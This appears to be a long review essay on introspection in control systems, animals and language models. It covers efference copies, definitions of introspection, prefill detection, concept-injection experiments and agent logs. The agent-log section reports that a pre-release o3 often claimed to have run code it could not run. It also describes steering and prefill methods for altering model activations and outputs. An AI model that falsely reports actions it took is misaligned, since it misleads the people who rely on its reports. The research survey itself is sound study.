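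One game-playing system shows that the signal itself may contribute little. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) wanted to train artificial agents to cooperate with people. They used a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. To imitate human players, they built agents with human-like delays. Such an agent sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, its inputs take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to act, and it must wait an average of 120 to 150 milliseconds after each new input before making another.

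At every frame the agent chooses an input, but the game may carry it out, hold it back or discard it. A human player can feel which key is down, but the agent would otherwise have to work out which thruster it was firing from late and imprecise views of the spacecraft. Simmons and colleagues therefore add a ninth number to the eight that describe the spacecraft. It shows, without delay, the sideways input that the agent is currently executing. They call it an efference copy, although it records the input that took effect, which may differ from the one the agent requested.

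They withhold the timers that control the recovery period and the minimum length of an input, reasoning that people have no introspective access to their own recovery period. The agent has a memory, so it might still estimate the recovery period by counting frames, but the estimate would be rough because the game draws the length of each recovery at random, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 frames. Even an agent that knew exactly when a recovery had started, and how long recoveries usually last, would typically be wrong by about 36 milliseconds about when it could act again.

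The same study also trains a second type of agent, which controls the main engine and cooperates with the first. Both agents receive the current sideways input as a ninth number, which describes the first agent's own action but, for the second agent, describes its partner's. The two cases differ only in the arrangement around the number and in what each network has learned to do with it. If either agent represents the input as its own or as another's, that representation must come from the network's later processing, and the study was not designed to test for it.

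### Is every self-regulating system introspective?

One response is to drop the requirement that a system must represent a state as its own. Kammerer and Frankish do this deliberately, to include forms of introspection unlike the human one. They require only that a system can use a representation of its current mental states to control its behaviour. In one of their imaginary cases, people cannot detect their emotions directly, but an unconscious system monitors their behaviour for signs of emotion. When an angry person raises her voice and others react with fear, she literally sees red, which is how she learns that she is angry.

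Another of their imaginary creatures, the "controller", introspects its states only as abilities. A human might introspect the belief that her card's PIN is 3336, but this creature would notice only that it can pay for things. This is perhaps the most favourable description possible of a forward model, which does specify what a system can bring about from its present position. But a forward model in an arm controller describes what follows from a command, and it would do so equally well if an engineer had written it for someone else's arm.

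Zakharova objects that the definition is so broad that it covers ordinary self-regulation. She describes a smart heating system in which thermostats in several rooms exchange readings, send updates to the owner's phone and learn the best night-time temperature from how the owner sleeps. The system monitors itself, communicates its findings and adjusts its behaviour, but she thinks calling this introspection would be trivial. The human body also regulates sweating and immune responses without anyone introspecting them.

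Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a heating system has no mental states to represent. Zakharova anticipates this reply and argues that their definition does not require a system to represent its mental states *as* mental. The monitoring could therefore work the same way in a heating system as in a system with mental states, and the only difference would be whether the monitored states were mental. She adds that if the states of a thermostat network closely matched a person's mental states, the person could introspect by reading the thermostats.

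The heating example is weaker than it looks, because room temperatures are states of the plant. A system that measures them is monitoring the house. The question of introspection would arise only if the system monitored its own schedule or its estimates of the owner's habits. Kammerer and Frankish also assume that introspective information is available throughout the system, which rules out sweating as a case of introspection. Her example of reading the thermostats is more effective, because Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist's brain scan only for being too slow, so a fast enough readout would apparently count.

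They might accept that. Their definition is a tool for comparing possible minds, and they suggest that anyone who finds it too loose can use another word for what it covers. This removes the disagreement about the word but weakens the argument from forward models. If introspection means self-monitoring in this loose sense, we learn little more from the conclusion that a controller introspects than that it has informational access to certain states.

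### Three machines and four definitions

Other definitions apply to reports. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025), according to Zakharova, look for reports that are accurate and causally linked to the internal state they describe. They accept reports that a system reaches by reasoning about its own earlier output. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. As Singh and colleagues explain it, a system must report on itself more reliably than any process available to someone else that uses the same amount of computation or less. This is a demanding form of privileged access, which means having information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

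Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for counting a system's report about its own state as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. It must be internal, meaning that the system didn't learn about the state by reading its own outputs. It must also come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the system registers a fact about its state before reporting it. If something pushes a system towards the word "love" and it says "I am thinking about love", the push may have produced the last word without the system first recognising that it was thinking about love.

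To compare the definitions, suppose an engineer fits each of three machines with a display that turns a signal into a sentence. The thermostat's display shows "My switch is on". The predictive cruise control, which calculates its speed one second ahead, shows "My throttle is at 0.57". The lander agent, whose ninth number indicates its current input, shows "I am firing the left thruster".

| Definition | Thermostat | Predictive cruise control | Lander agent |
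|---|---|---|---|
| Kammerer and Frankish | No, a switch position is not a mental state | Only if a throttle setting counts as something like an intention | Doubtful, because the signal gives the executed input and not the requested one |
| Comsa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No, an observer can check the switch | No, an observer can measure the throttle | No, an observer can see the thruster fire |
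| Lindsey | Meets accuracy, grounding and internality | Meets accuracy, grounding and internality | Meets accuracy and grounding |

All three pass the test of an accurate report with the right cause, though Comsa and Shanahan designed it for language models and might not want to apply it to a thermostat. None passes the test of Song and colleagues, because the reported states are also visible from outside. A display of the cruise control's stored value z would come closer to passing. An observer can still work it out from the throttle setting u and the speed error e:

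z = (u − 0.5e)/0.1,

which takes one multiplication, one subtraction and one division. Reading z directly takes less work than that, so the display might technically win, but only because the observer has to do three sums. For the lander agent's timers the advantage is on the other side. Anyone who can inspect the game's program knows when the agent will be able to act again, and the agent does not.

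Lindsey's criterion of internality separates the lander agent from most animals. The agent's ninth number records an input after it has taken effect in the game, so the agent learns what it did from its own output. A cricket's efference copy branches off inside the nervous system and remains even after an experimenter cuts the nerves to the muscles.

None of the displays needs a metacognitive representation, since each translates a signal directly into words. Lindsey does not claim to have shown such representations directly in language models either. He tests for them indirectly by asking questions that the system could not answer from the state alone, such as whether it notices anything unexpected in its own thinking. Answering "yes" would require a further step after the state.

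A cruise control could take such a step. Suppose a lamp labelled "Something unexpected is happening to me" lights up whenever the measured speed differs from the predicted speed by more than 0.5 m/s. On an unexpected slope of 4 degrees, the difference is about 0.7 m/s, so the lamp correctly comes on. The system produces the lamp's signal by comparing two of its internal values, but the comparison is just a subtraction and a threshold. Singh and colleagues make the same objection with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a neural network's internal values, its activations, become large enough. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring the activations as such. To tell whether a report involves more than this, researchers need cases in which the two explanations lead to different predictions, and eventually evidence about the mechanism.

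### Control without self-description

The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that a system can know something about its own states without describing them. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), she argues that metacognition, the evaluation of one's own thinking, is a form of control. For example, a person trying to remember a name feels how likely she is to succeed and uses that feeling to decide whether to keep trying. On Proust's account, the feeling depends on cues from the mental activity itself, such as how easily an answer is forming, and the person can use it without having the concept of a memory.

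Animals are the main test case. Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys an image and later let them either take a memory test or decline it for a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not avoid. Suppose a correct answer is worth three times as much as declining, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. A monkey should then take the test whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. To do that, it needs some signal that varies with the strength of its memory.

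Sceptics explain this signal without metacognition. Peter Carruthers (not the Carruthers who defends the comparator account) argued in 2008 that such behaviour needs no representation of one's own mental states. A faint memory could make the test less attractive, just as a small fruit is less attractive than a large one. Singh and colleagues note that progress in this dispute required evidence from both the brain and behaviour.

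Proust can agree with Carruthers that the monkey has no second-order representation and still call its behaviour metacognitive, because the monkey monitors and controls its own remembering. She gives control theory a larger role in self-knowledge than Singh and colleagues do. But the reaching controller is not metacognitive on her view, because a metacognitive controller has to regulate a cognitive activity, and an arm movement is not one. The process that reduces the controller's reliance on a failing forward model is a better candidate.

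### Self-knowledge as interpretation

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers also challenges the human standard assumed in the argument. He argues that people know their own beliefs and intentions mostly by interpreting evidence such as their behavior, situation, inner speech and imagery, using the same ability they use to understand others. Schwengerer points out that even this theory gives people a small advantage in knowing their own minds, because they have more evidence about themselves than about anyone else.

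The driver who says "I was about to turn left" would then be interpreting herself. She might rely on a mental image of the junction or a few words of inner speech, which her passenger could not observe. A forward model could help produce that evidence by generating imagery from commands that never reach the muscles. It would contribute to her self-knowledge, but it would not itself amount to knowledge of her plan.

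This theory explains why Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the position of the stockings. It has more trouble explaining thoughts that seem to come without images, words or behaviour to interpret, and its critics doubt that people always have enough such evidence. If the theory is right, few human reports about intentions come from inspecting those intentions directly. A definition of introspection that requires direct inspection would then exclude people as well as machines. If the definition allows interpretation, any system that can draw conclusions about itself from good evidence would qualify, even without an efference copy.

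### A useful model and an inaccurate report

Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, presents a theory in which a controller does model one of its own processes. He uses "attention" to mean the process by which the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others. The brain has to control this process, and control systems benefit from a model of what they control. He therefore proposes that the brain has an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention, just as it has a body schema that helps it control the limbs.

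Graziano introduces the theory with an imaginary robot looking at an apple. The robot has a model of the apple and a language system that can search its models, so it can answer that the apple is red and round. When asked whether it is aware of the apple, it finds no information about awareness. Adding a model of itself lets it describe its body and its history, but still not its relation to the apple. Graziano then adds a model of attention, which describes attention as taking hold of something. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals because the robot doesn't need those details to control its attention. When asked about its relation to the apple, the robot now says that it has a mental possession of the apple, and that this possession has no physical properties.

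The robot reports what its model contains. The report is correct that the robot is attending to the apple, but wrong that attention is non-physical. That error comes from the simplification that lets the model run with little computation. Graziano compares this to colour. People report that an apple is red, although the apple just tends to reflect some wavelengths more than others.

If he is right, the argument from forward models only partly succeeds. The system represents one of its own processes, connects it to a model of itself, and can use the result in speech, so it comes close to meeting both conditions for introspective access. But a system can have good control without an accurate account of how it works. Lindsey's first criterion therefore has to apply to each part of a report separately, since one sentence can correctly identify what a system is attending to and misdescribe what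 attention is.

When people attend to something without being aware of it, Graziano treats this as a failure of the model. He predicts that their attention will then be less stable and easier to disturb, as an arm is when an anaesthetic removes the sense of its position.

Researchers have also tested the claim about control in artificial neural networks. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent to follow a moving target with a movable region of attention. It learned the task well when it received a representation of where its attention was, and did much worse without one. Piefke and colleagues (2024) gave an agent spare capacity and let it learn how to use it. The harder it was for the agent to infer the position of its attention from its input, the more it used the spare capacity to track that position. Similarly, a forward model is most useful in a Kalman filter when the sensors are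 poor.

These results support the idea that modelling attention helps to control it. They do not test Graziano's explanation of why people describe their awareness as they do, because neither agent described anything. The information Wilterson and Graziano supplied, the current position of attention, is also similar to the lander agent's ninth number. A system can use such a number without a theory of what attention is.

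### Reafference and subjectivity

Some researchers connect self-produced sensation to having a point of view, which is different from introspection. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposed in 2005 that the brain removes the effects of an animal's own movements from its sensory input and constructs a stable world, centred on the body, in which the animal can choose what to do next. Merker considers this arrangement the basis of consciousness, but an animal could have it without representing any of its own mental states.

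In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) argue that much early sensing responded to the animal's own actions, for example when swimming changed the flow of water over its body. Such sensing could help many cells act as one unit, which they call a body-self. They point out that an animal can have reafference without any internal copy of its commands, and they think such copies evolved later. If so, efference copies can't have given animals their first body-self.

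Both proposals plausibly explain why an animal needs to separate its own effects from events in the world. They give much weaker grounds for concluding that the animal has experiences. A vacuum-cleaning robot can subtract its own motion from its camera image and keep a map with itself at the centre. Merker can reply that brains combine these abilities with needs and choices between goals, but then his explanation depends largely on those additions.

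In *Control Consciousness*, Mandik (2010) argues that motor signals contribute directly to the experience of acting. If that experience came only from the senses, someone with an anaesthetised arm could try to move it without being aware of trying, which he finds implausible. Jesse Prinz holds instead that a forward model produces an anticipated bodily sensation, and that even the experience of control is therefore sensory.

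Mandik accepts that many motor commands are unconscious, as when someone acts absent-mindedly. He therefore adds two requirements for consciousness. The signals must be at an intermediate level, between an abstract goal such as grabbing a mug and the commands to individual muscles, and activity must pass back and forth between more and less abstract representations. He suggests that this two-way activity serves as a forward model. If Mandik is right, consciousness requires more than a copy of a command, because the copy's place in the motor hierarchy also matters.

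A system could also have experiences without introspective access to them. Kammerer and Frankish describe a possible creature that has experiences but forms no introspective representations of them, so it cannot make judgements about them. They think that the felt quality of experience is an illusion. But anyone who believes that this quality is real, and that animals or infants can feel pain without reflecting on it, has to accept that experience can occur without introspection.

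Many philosophers think that whether a system matters morally depends on sentience, which Zakharova defines as the capacity for positive or negative experiences. Evidence about a system's access to its own states is relevant to sentience only given a theory that connects access to experience, and the existing theories disagree. If Simmons and colleagues gave the lander agent its timers as a tenth and an eleventh number, it would have more information about its own states, but that alone would be no reason to think it could suffer.

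## What information a language model has about its own processing

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for generating the next, much as an animal senses the effects of its own movements. Whether the model also has anything like an efference copy depends on which of its earlier computations are available to later ones.

### Tokens, layers and the cache

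A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. A separate routine, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

At every token position, a language model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which each layer in a stack updates in turn. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains that at the first layer this list encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a fixed matrix can convert the list into scores for the next token.

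Attention carries information from one position to another. At each layer, every position produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions, and copies more of the value from the positions that match best. New tokens never change earlier keys and values, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them.

Let h(ℓ, t) stand for the activations after layer ℓ at position t. Then

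h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ(h(ℓ−1, 1), h(ℓ−1, 2), …, h(ℓ−1, t)),

where F_ℓ is the computation that layer ℓ performs. A layer can read only what the layer below it has produced, at the same position or an earlier one. In a model with 40 layers, this limits what position 101 can learn from position 100.

| Result at position 100 | Layers that can read it at position 101 |
|---|---|
| Ready after layer 10 | 11 to 40 |
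| Ready after layer 30 | 31 to 40 |
| Ready after layer 40 | None |

A model can get around the limit by writing a result out as text. If a 40-layer model works out by layer 30 that a sum is 42, the lower layers at later positions cannot use that result until the model writes "42". The token then enters at the first layer, so all 40 layers can use it. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations at one position consist of thousands of numbers.

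The activations are determined entirely by the text and the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. An observer with a copy of the model could therefore recompute them. The model could still have privileged access to its activations compared with an observer who has only the text and so can't recompute them.

### The comparison with a control system

| Control system | Language model | Main difference |
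|---|---|---|
| Command | The token the sampler picks | The network supplies only the probabilities |
| Reafference | The model's own words, read back | They return exactly as written |
| Exafference | The user's words | They enter by the same route as the model's own |
| Efference copy | Cached activations from just before the token | They reflect the probabilities, not the choice |

Suppose the text so far is "I would like a cup of", and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.39 and "bread" 0.001. The activations at "of" carry information about these probabilities. They don't show which token the sampler picked, so the model gets that information only when it processes the token at the next position. A monkey's efference copy specifies the direction and length of an eye movement before the eye moves, whereas the model's cached activations are closer to a record of which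 tokens it was likely to produce.

An efference copy exists only if the system sends a command. When a doctor lifts a patient's relaxed arm, the absence of a copy is evidence that the patient's nervous system sent no command. A language model, however, computes a prediction at every position, even in the user's message, where the sampler plays no part. If a user inserts "tea" into the model's answer where the model might well have written it, the activations are the same as if the sampler had picked the word. The model can therefore estimate how likely it was to write "tea", but no process inside it can determine whether it did.

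The comparison fails in a third way, because the model has no obvious need to cancel its own words. To continue its text coherently, it has to process its own words as fully as the user's.

In a chat, special markers show whose turn it is, and the model can usually use them to tell its own words from the user's. The markers are unreliable when a developer or user writes part of the model's answer in advance, which is called prefilling. The model then has to judge whether the words are its own by how well they fit what it would have written.

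### Surprise at a word just read

One measure of fit is surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token before reading it. In the example above, "tea" has a surprise of 0.5 nats, "coffee" 0.9 and "bread" 6.9. High surprise is evidence that someone else wrote the word, though the sampler would also pick "bread" about one time in a thousand.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models represent this surprise internally and that it affects what they do next. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is low when the model is confident of the next token. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and then every model read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. Having every model read all the answers controls for the possibility that one model's answers are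 simply easier to predict.

The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. It was also nearly absent in models trained only to predict text, and appeared after post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. Post-trained models also largely settled the topic of an open-ended answer before writing its first token, and a prefill on a different topic raised their entropy.

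Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the model uses the information its activations carry. They could read several quantities from the activations, including the entropy of the coming prediction. Changing the activations along the pattern that tracked this entropy hardly changed the model's output, but changing the representation of surprise, or how unexpected the last word was, did alter it. By the definition used here, the model has informational access to this surprise, whereas a pattern that nothing uses would give it no access.

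### Asking whether the model meant it

Lindsey tested whether models use their earlier activations when they report whether a word was their own. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

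In other trials, he used concept injection, adding the activation pattern for a known concept to the model's activations. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this pattern at the positions of the original sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, then more often accepted the inserted word as intended. It also made up explanations for why it had chosen the word.

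Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and an inserted word. He compared trials with no injection, trials with the matching concept injected, and trials with the concept for another random word injected, to check whether any disturbance would make the model accept its answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply called the word an accident. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, since the injection might have overwritten what it read.

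Injecting the matching concept reduced the denials only within a certain range of layers, and the effect was largest slightly over halfway through them. Injecting it two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best when he asked models to detect injected concepts, did not reduce the denials. Injecting it after the inserted word, while the model was processing the question about its intention, did not reduce them either. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many other models showed smaller ones.

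Lindsey proposes that some circuit checks the word in the answer against the model's earlier activations. Attention could do this if the query represented the word that appeared and the key represented the word the model had been about to produce. A good match would then count as evidence that the word was intended. He calls the attention units that might do this "concordance heads", but the experiment did not test for them.

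The proposed circuit resembles the comparator in accounts of the sense of agency, because a match with an earlier prediction counts as a sign that the system was responsible. It can also go wrong in a similar way, since injecting "bread" before the inserted word affects the model's claim much as an advance hint of an outcome affects people's sense of agency. But *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) points out that similar reports in natural language can make two systems seem to share a mechanism when they don't. The circuit's prediction is also not made from a copy of a command.

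### Stored expectations or a fresh calculation

A model could also judge the word without consulting its earlier expectations, by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have said, and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely answer. Or the injection might simply have made it more likely to talk about bread. The three explanations predict different results.

| Injection | Model checks earlier activations | Model recalculates from the words | Model is drawn to the concept |
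|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Matching concept, before the word | Intended | Accident | Intended |
| Matching concept, after the word | Accident | Accident | Intended |
| Unrelated concept, before the word | Accident | Accident | Accident |

The results fit the second column best, although the injection changed only some of the answers. They are good evidence that earlier activations affect the report, but weaker evidence that those activations record an intention. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between rereading the words and consulting a stored intention. Adding "bread" to the activations at a middle layer might make the model represent the sentence as partly about bread, even if it can still copy the words. A recalculation from those altered activations would then rate "bread" as a natural answer.

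The same check would help a model that only predicts other people's writing. Someone who types a nonsensical word online often apologises in the next message, so a good text predictor should detect words that do not fit, whoever wrote them. If the circuit developed for that purpose, it compares a text with expectations about the text. Introspective access also requires representing those expectations as the model's own, which the circuit need not do.

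kindgracekind, a blogger, raises a different objection. The injection may change what the model later reports without showing how it normally spots an inserted word. The blogger suggests leaving the activations alone and adding something trivial, such as a few spaces, to the start of the text after the model has written it. If the model then became worse at spotting insertions, it would probably be relying on the match between its expectations and its words. A negative result would mean little, though, because a few spaces may hardly change the expectations.

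*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) identified a pattern of activations linked to claiming a text as one's own. Adding the pattern raised the model's rate of claiming texts it had not written from about 35% to about 80%. A change in a model's answers about authorship therefore doesn't always mean that its expectations have changed.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether models notice an injected concept, but its method also offers a stricter way to test whether information reaches an answer through the cache. The experimenters inject the concept only while the model builds the cache for the first exchange, then remove it before asking the question. The words of that exchange are already fixed, so any effect on the answer has to come through the stored activations.

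Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models report a prefill through a different mechanism from the one that adjusts their entropy. The model uses the reporting mechanism only when needed, just before it gives its verdict. Its response to an unexpected word can therefore be separate from its report of that word, just as people can correct a movement before they notice that anything was wrong.

### How well models recognise inserted text

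In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognise longer insertions. They chose harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the other option. They placed this text in the model's private reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn, then asked the model whether all the text was its own.

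Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. For inserted reasoning, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text, was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. The lower figures therefore reflect the prompting as well as the information the model had, as in the experiments on movement.

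Wang and colleagues also found that detection depended mainly on whether the insertion's style differed from the model's own. This result fits more than one explanation. The model may check the text against stored predictions, which would pick up the many unexpected tokens that an unfamiliar style produces, or it may notice the style from the text alone, as a careful reader who knew the model's style could.

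### What a model can put into words

A model may use information that it does not report. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that is available for verbal report. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activations would, on average, affect what the model says later:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's final conversion into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more ready to say. J_ℓ is an average over many positions in a thousand texts, which separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the concept's role in one particular sentence. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these words can describe.

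In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". To test whether other parts of the activations could also change the answer, they split each concept's full pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The remainder's effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

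In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the experimenters swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar across eight passages. The model evidently had another representation of the language, which guided its writing but not its report.

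The model also keeps track of how long a line is so that it can start a new one at the right point. While it was continuing a text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number patterns did not move the line breaks. When the experimenters asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". Asking the question seems to make the information reportable, although the model might instead calculate the length separately to answer. In the drawing experiment, by contrast, most people could not say which way their hand had gone even when asked directly.

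The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an approximation. Because it is designed to find words the model is ready to output, it is unsurprising that the patterns it finds affect the model's reports. The stronger evidence is that the same patterns affect reasoning the model does not write out. While the model worked out the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", and replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

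A representation can be reportable without being introspective. "Spanish" describes the passage and "spider" describes an animal, so both are about the world. Some other words in the lens are better candidates for self-description. When the experimenters told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange" but also "imagine" and "thinking". The last two may represent what the model was doing, or only what the instruction told it to do. When a prefill went against the model's preferences, the lens showed "BUT", which could mean the model was monitoring its own answer or just reacting to an unexpected argument.

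### What an agent's log records

An agent built on a language model can take actions as well as write text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that wraps around it. The harness constructs the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and keeps track of the task. Many harnesses also keep a log of actions and results, and include some or all of it in the input for the next step.

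Suppose an agent repairing a program asks to change line 40, the harness makes the change, and a test then fails. The log records the request and the result, so it contains both a copy of the command and the reafference that followed. If the harness blocks the change, a complete log still shows the request, just as a person who tries to move a strapped-down hand still produces an efference copy. But the agent gets this record by reading text that anyone else could read, and the record is only as reliable as the harness. If the harness logs a change it never made, the agent has no independent copy to check against.

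The log may also leave out why the agent chose line 40. Models often write out private reasoning before they act, and some harnesses discard it afterwards to save space. The cached activations for the reasoning are then lost too. Activations for the later text had drawn on the reasoning through attention, and the software normally has to recompute them without it. Suppose two agents run the same model, and one changed line 40 because it was the safest repair while the other did so because it was the quickest. If their inputs are identical once the reasoning is gone, the model will assign each possible explanation the same probability in both cases. Either agent might still guess its reason correctly, as might an engineer reading the same log.

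In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. Transluce suggested that one of several causes might be that the model's earlier reasoning is discarded. When asked how it got an earlier answer, a model may no longer have the information, and may give a plausible account instead of stating that the information is missing.

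Wang and colleagues' 2026 study measured a related ability, whether a model can tell if earlier steps in an agent's record were its own. When the record showed serious misbehaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 88% of the inserted histories as not its own. That figure is hard to interpret because the study had no comparable histories of the model's own misbehaviour, so a model that classified all bad conduct as someone else's would also score well.

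The study therefore also used harmless records. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software repairs from other models' fairly well but performed close to chance on ordinary chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 said that nearly all the repair records were not its own, including most of those from its own successful repairs. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded, so their answers partly reflected the outcome.

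Some of the apparent recognition came from the testing software, which added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed the results substantially. Opus 4.5 had correctly noticed the tags, but any other reader of the raw messages could have found them too.

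## Whether language models can detect and report their own internal states

To test whether a model has information about itself that a reader of the text lacks, researchers change the model's activations without changing the text, then ask the model about the change. Because the text gives no sign of the change, a model that reliably reports it must be using its activations.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

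Lindsey used concept injection for this purpose too. He made activation patterns for 50 words, as in the experiment on inserted words. A prompt then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. It ended by asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials he changed the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer:

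h′ = h + α v,

where h stands for the activations, v for the concept's pattern and α for the strength of the injection.

As before, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model learns about the injection from its own words. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence and changed its answer.

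Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20% of them, a "yes" is right at least 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03) = 87% of the time. A "no" is very weak evidence that there was no injection, because about 45% of the trials with that answer would still contain one.

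The type of failure depended on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, the model usually reported detecting nothing. Sometimes it reported no injected thought but mentioned the concept anyway. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it remarked that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was strong, the concept dominated the answer. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at higher strengths it produced garbled text.

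The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers seemed to reflect that concept.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have tested models with public weights, including Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, and Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The newest of these, Gemma 4, is from 2026. None is among the strongest models of that year, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

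### A bias towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often.

Small models can behave differently. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested injections at 40 combinations of layer and strength in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much each injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no", both on a question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were almost identical (correlation 0.999), so a "yes" from this model is no evidence that it detected anything.

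Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that Qwen3-235B had little general bias toward answering "yes" to simple factual questions. The bias appeared when they asked absurd questions phrased like the original one about injected thoughts. At one layer and strength, the model claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At some layers, though, it said "yes" more often to the question about itself than to any of the control questions, so the bias explains only part of the effect there.

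Another way to avoid the bias is to ask where the injection happened. Hahami and colleagues showed models a numbered list of five sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was, so a general tendency to say "yes" couldn't help. At the best layer and strength, the Llama model with 8 billion weights chose correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, while the model with 1 billion weights did no better than chance. But when the list had ten sentences and the results were averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, the larger model was right only 16.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

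### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can detect that something has changed without identifying what. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported up to 53.9% of the injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases. The maximums for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false positive in the few dozen control trials.

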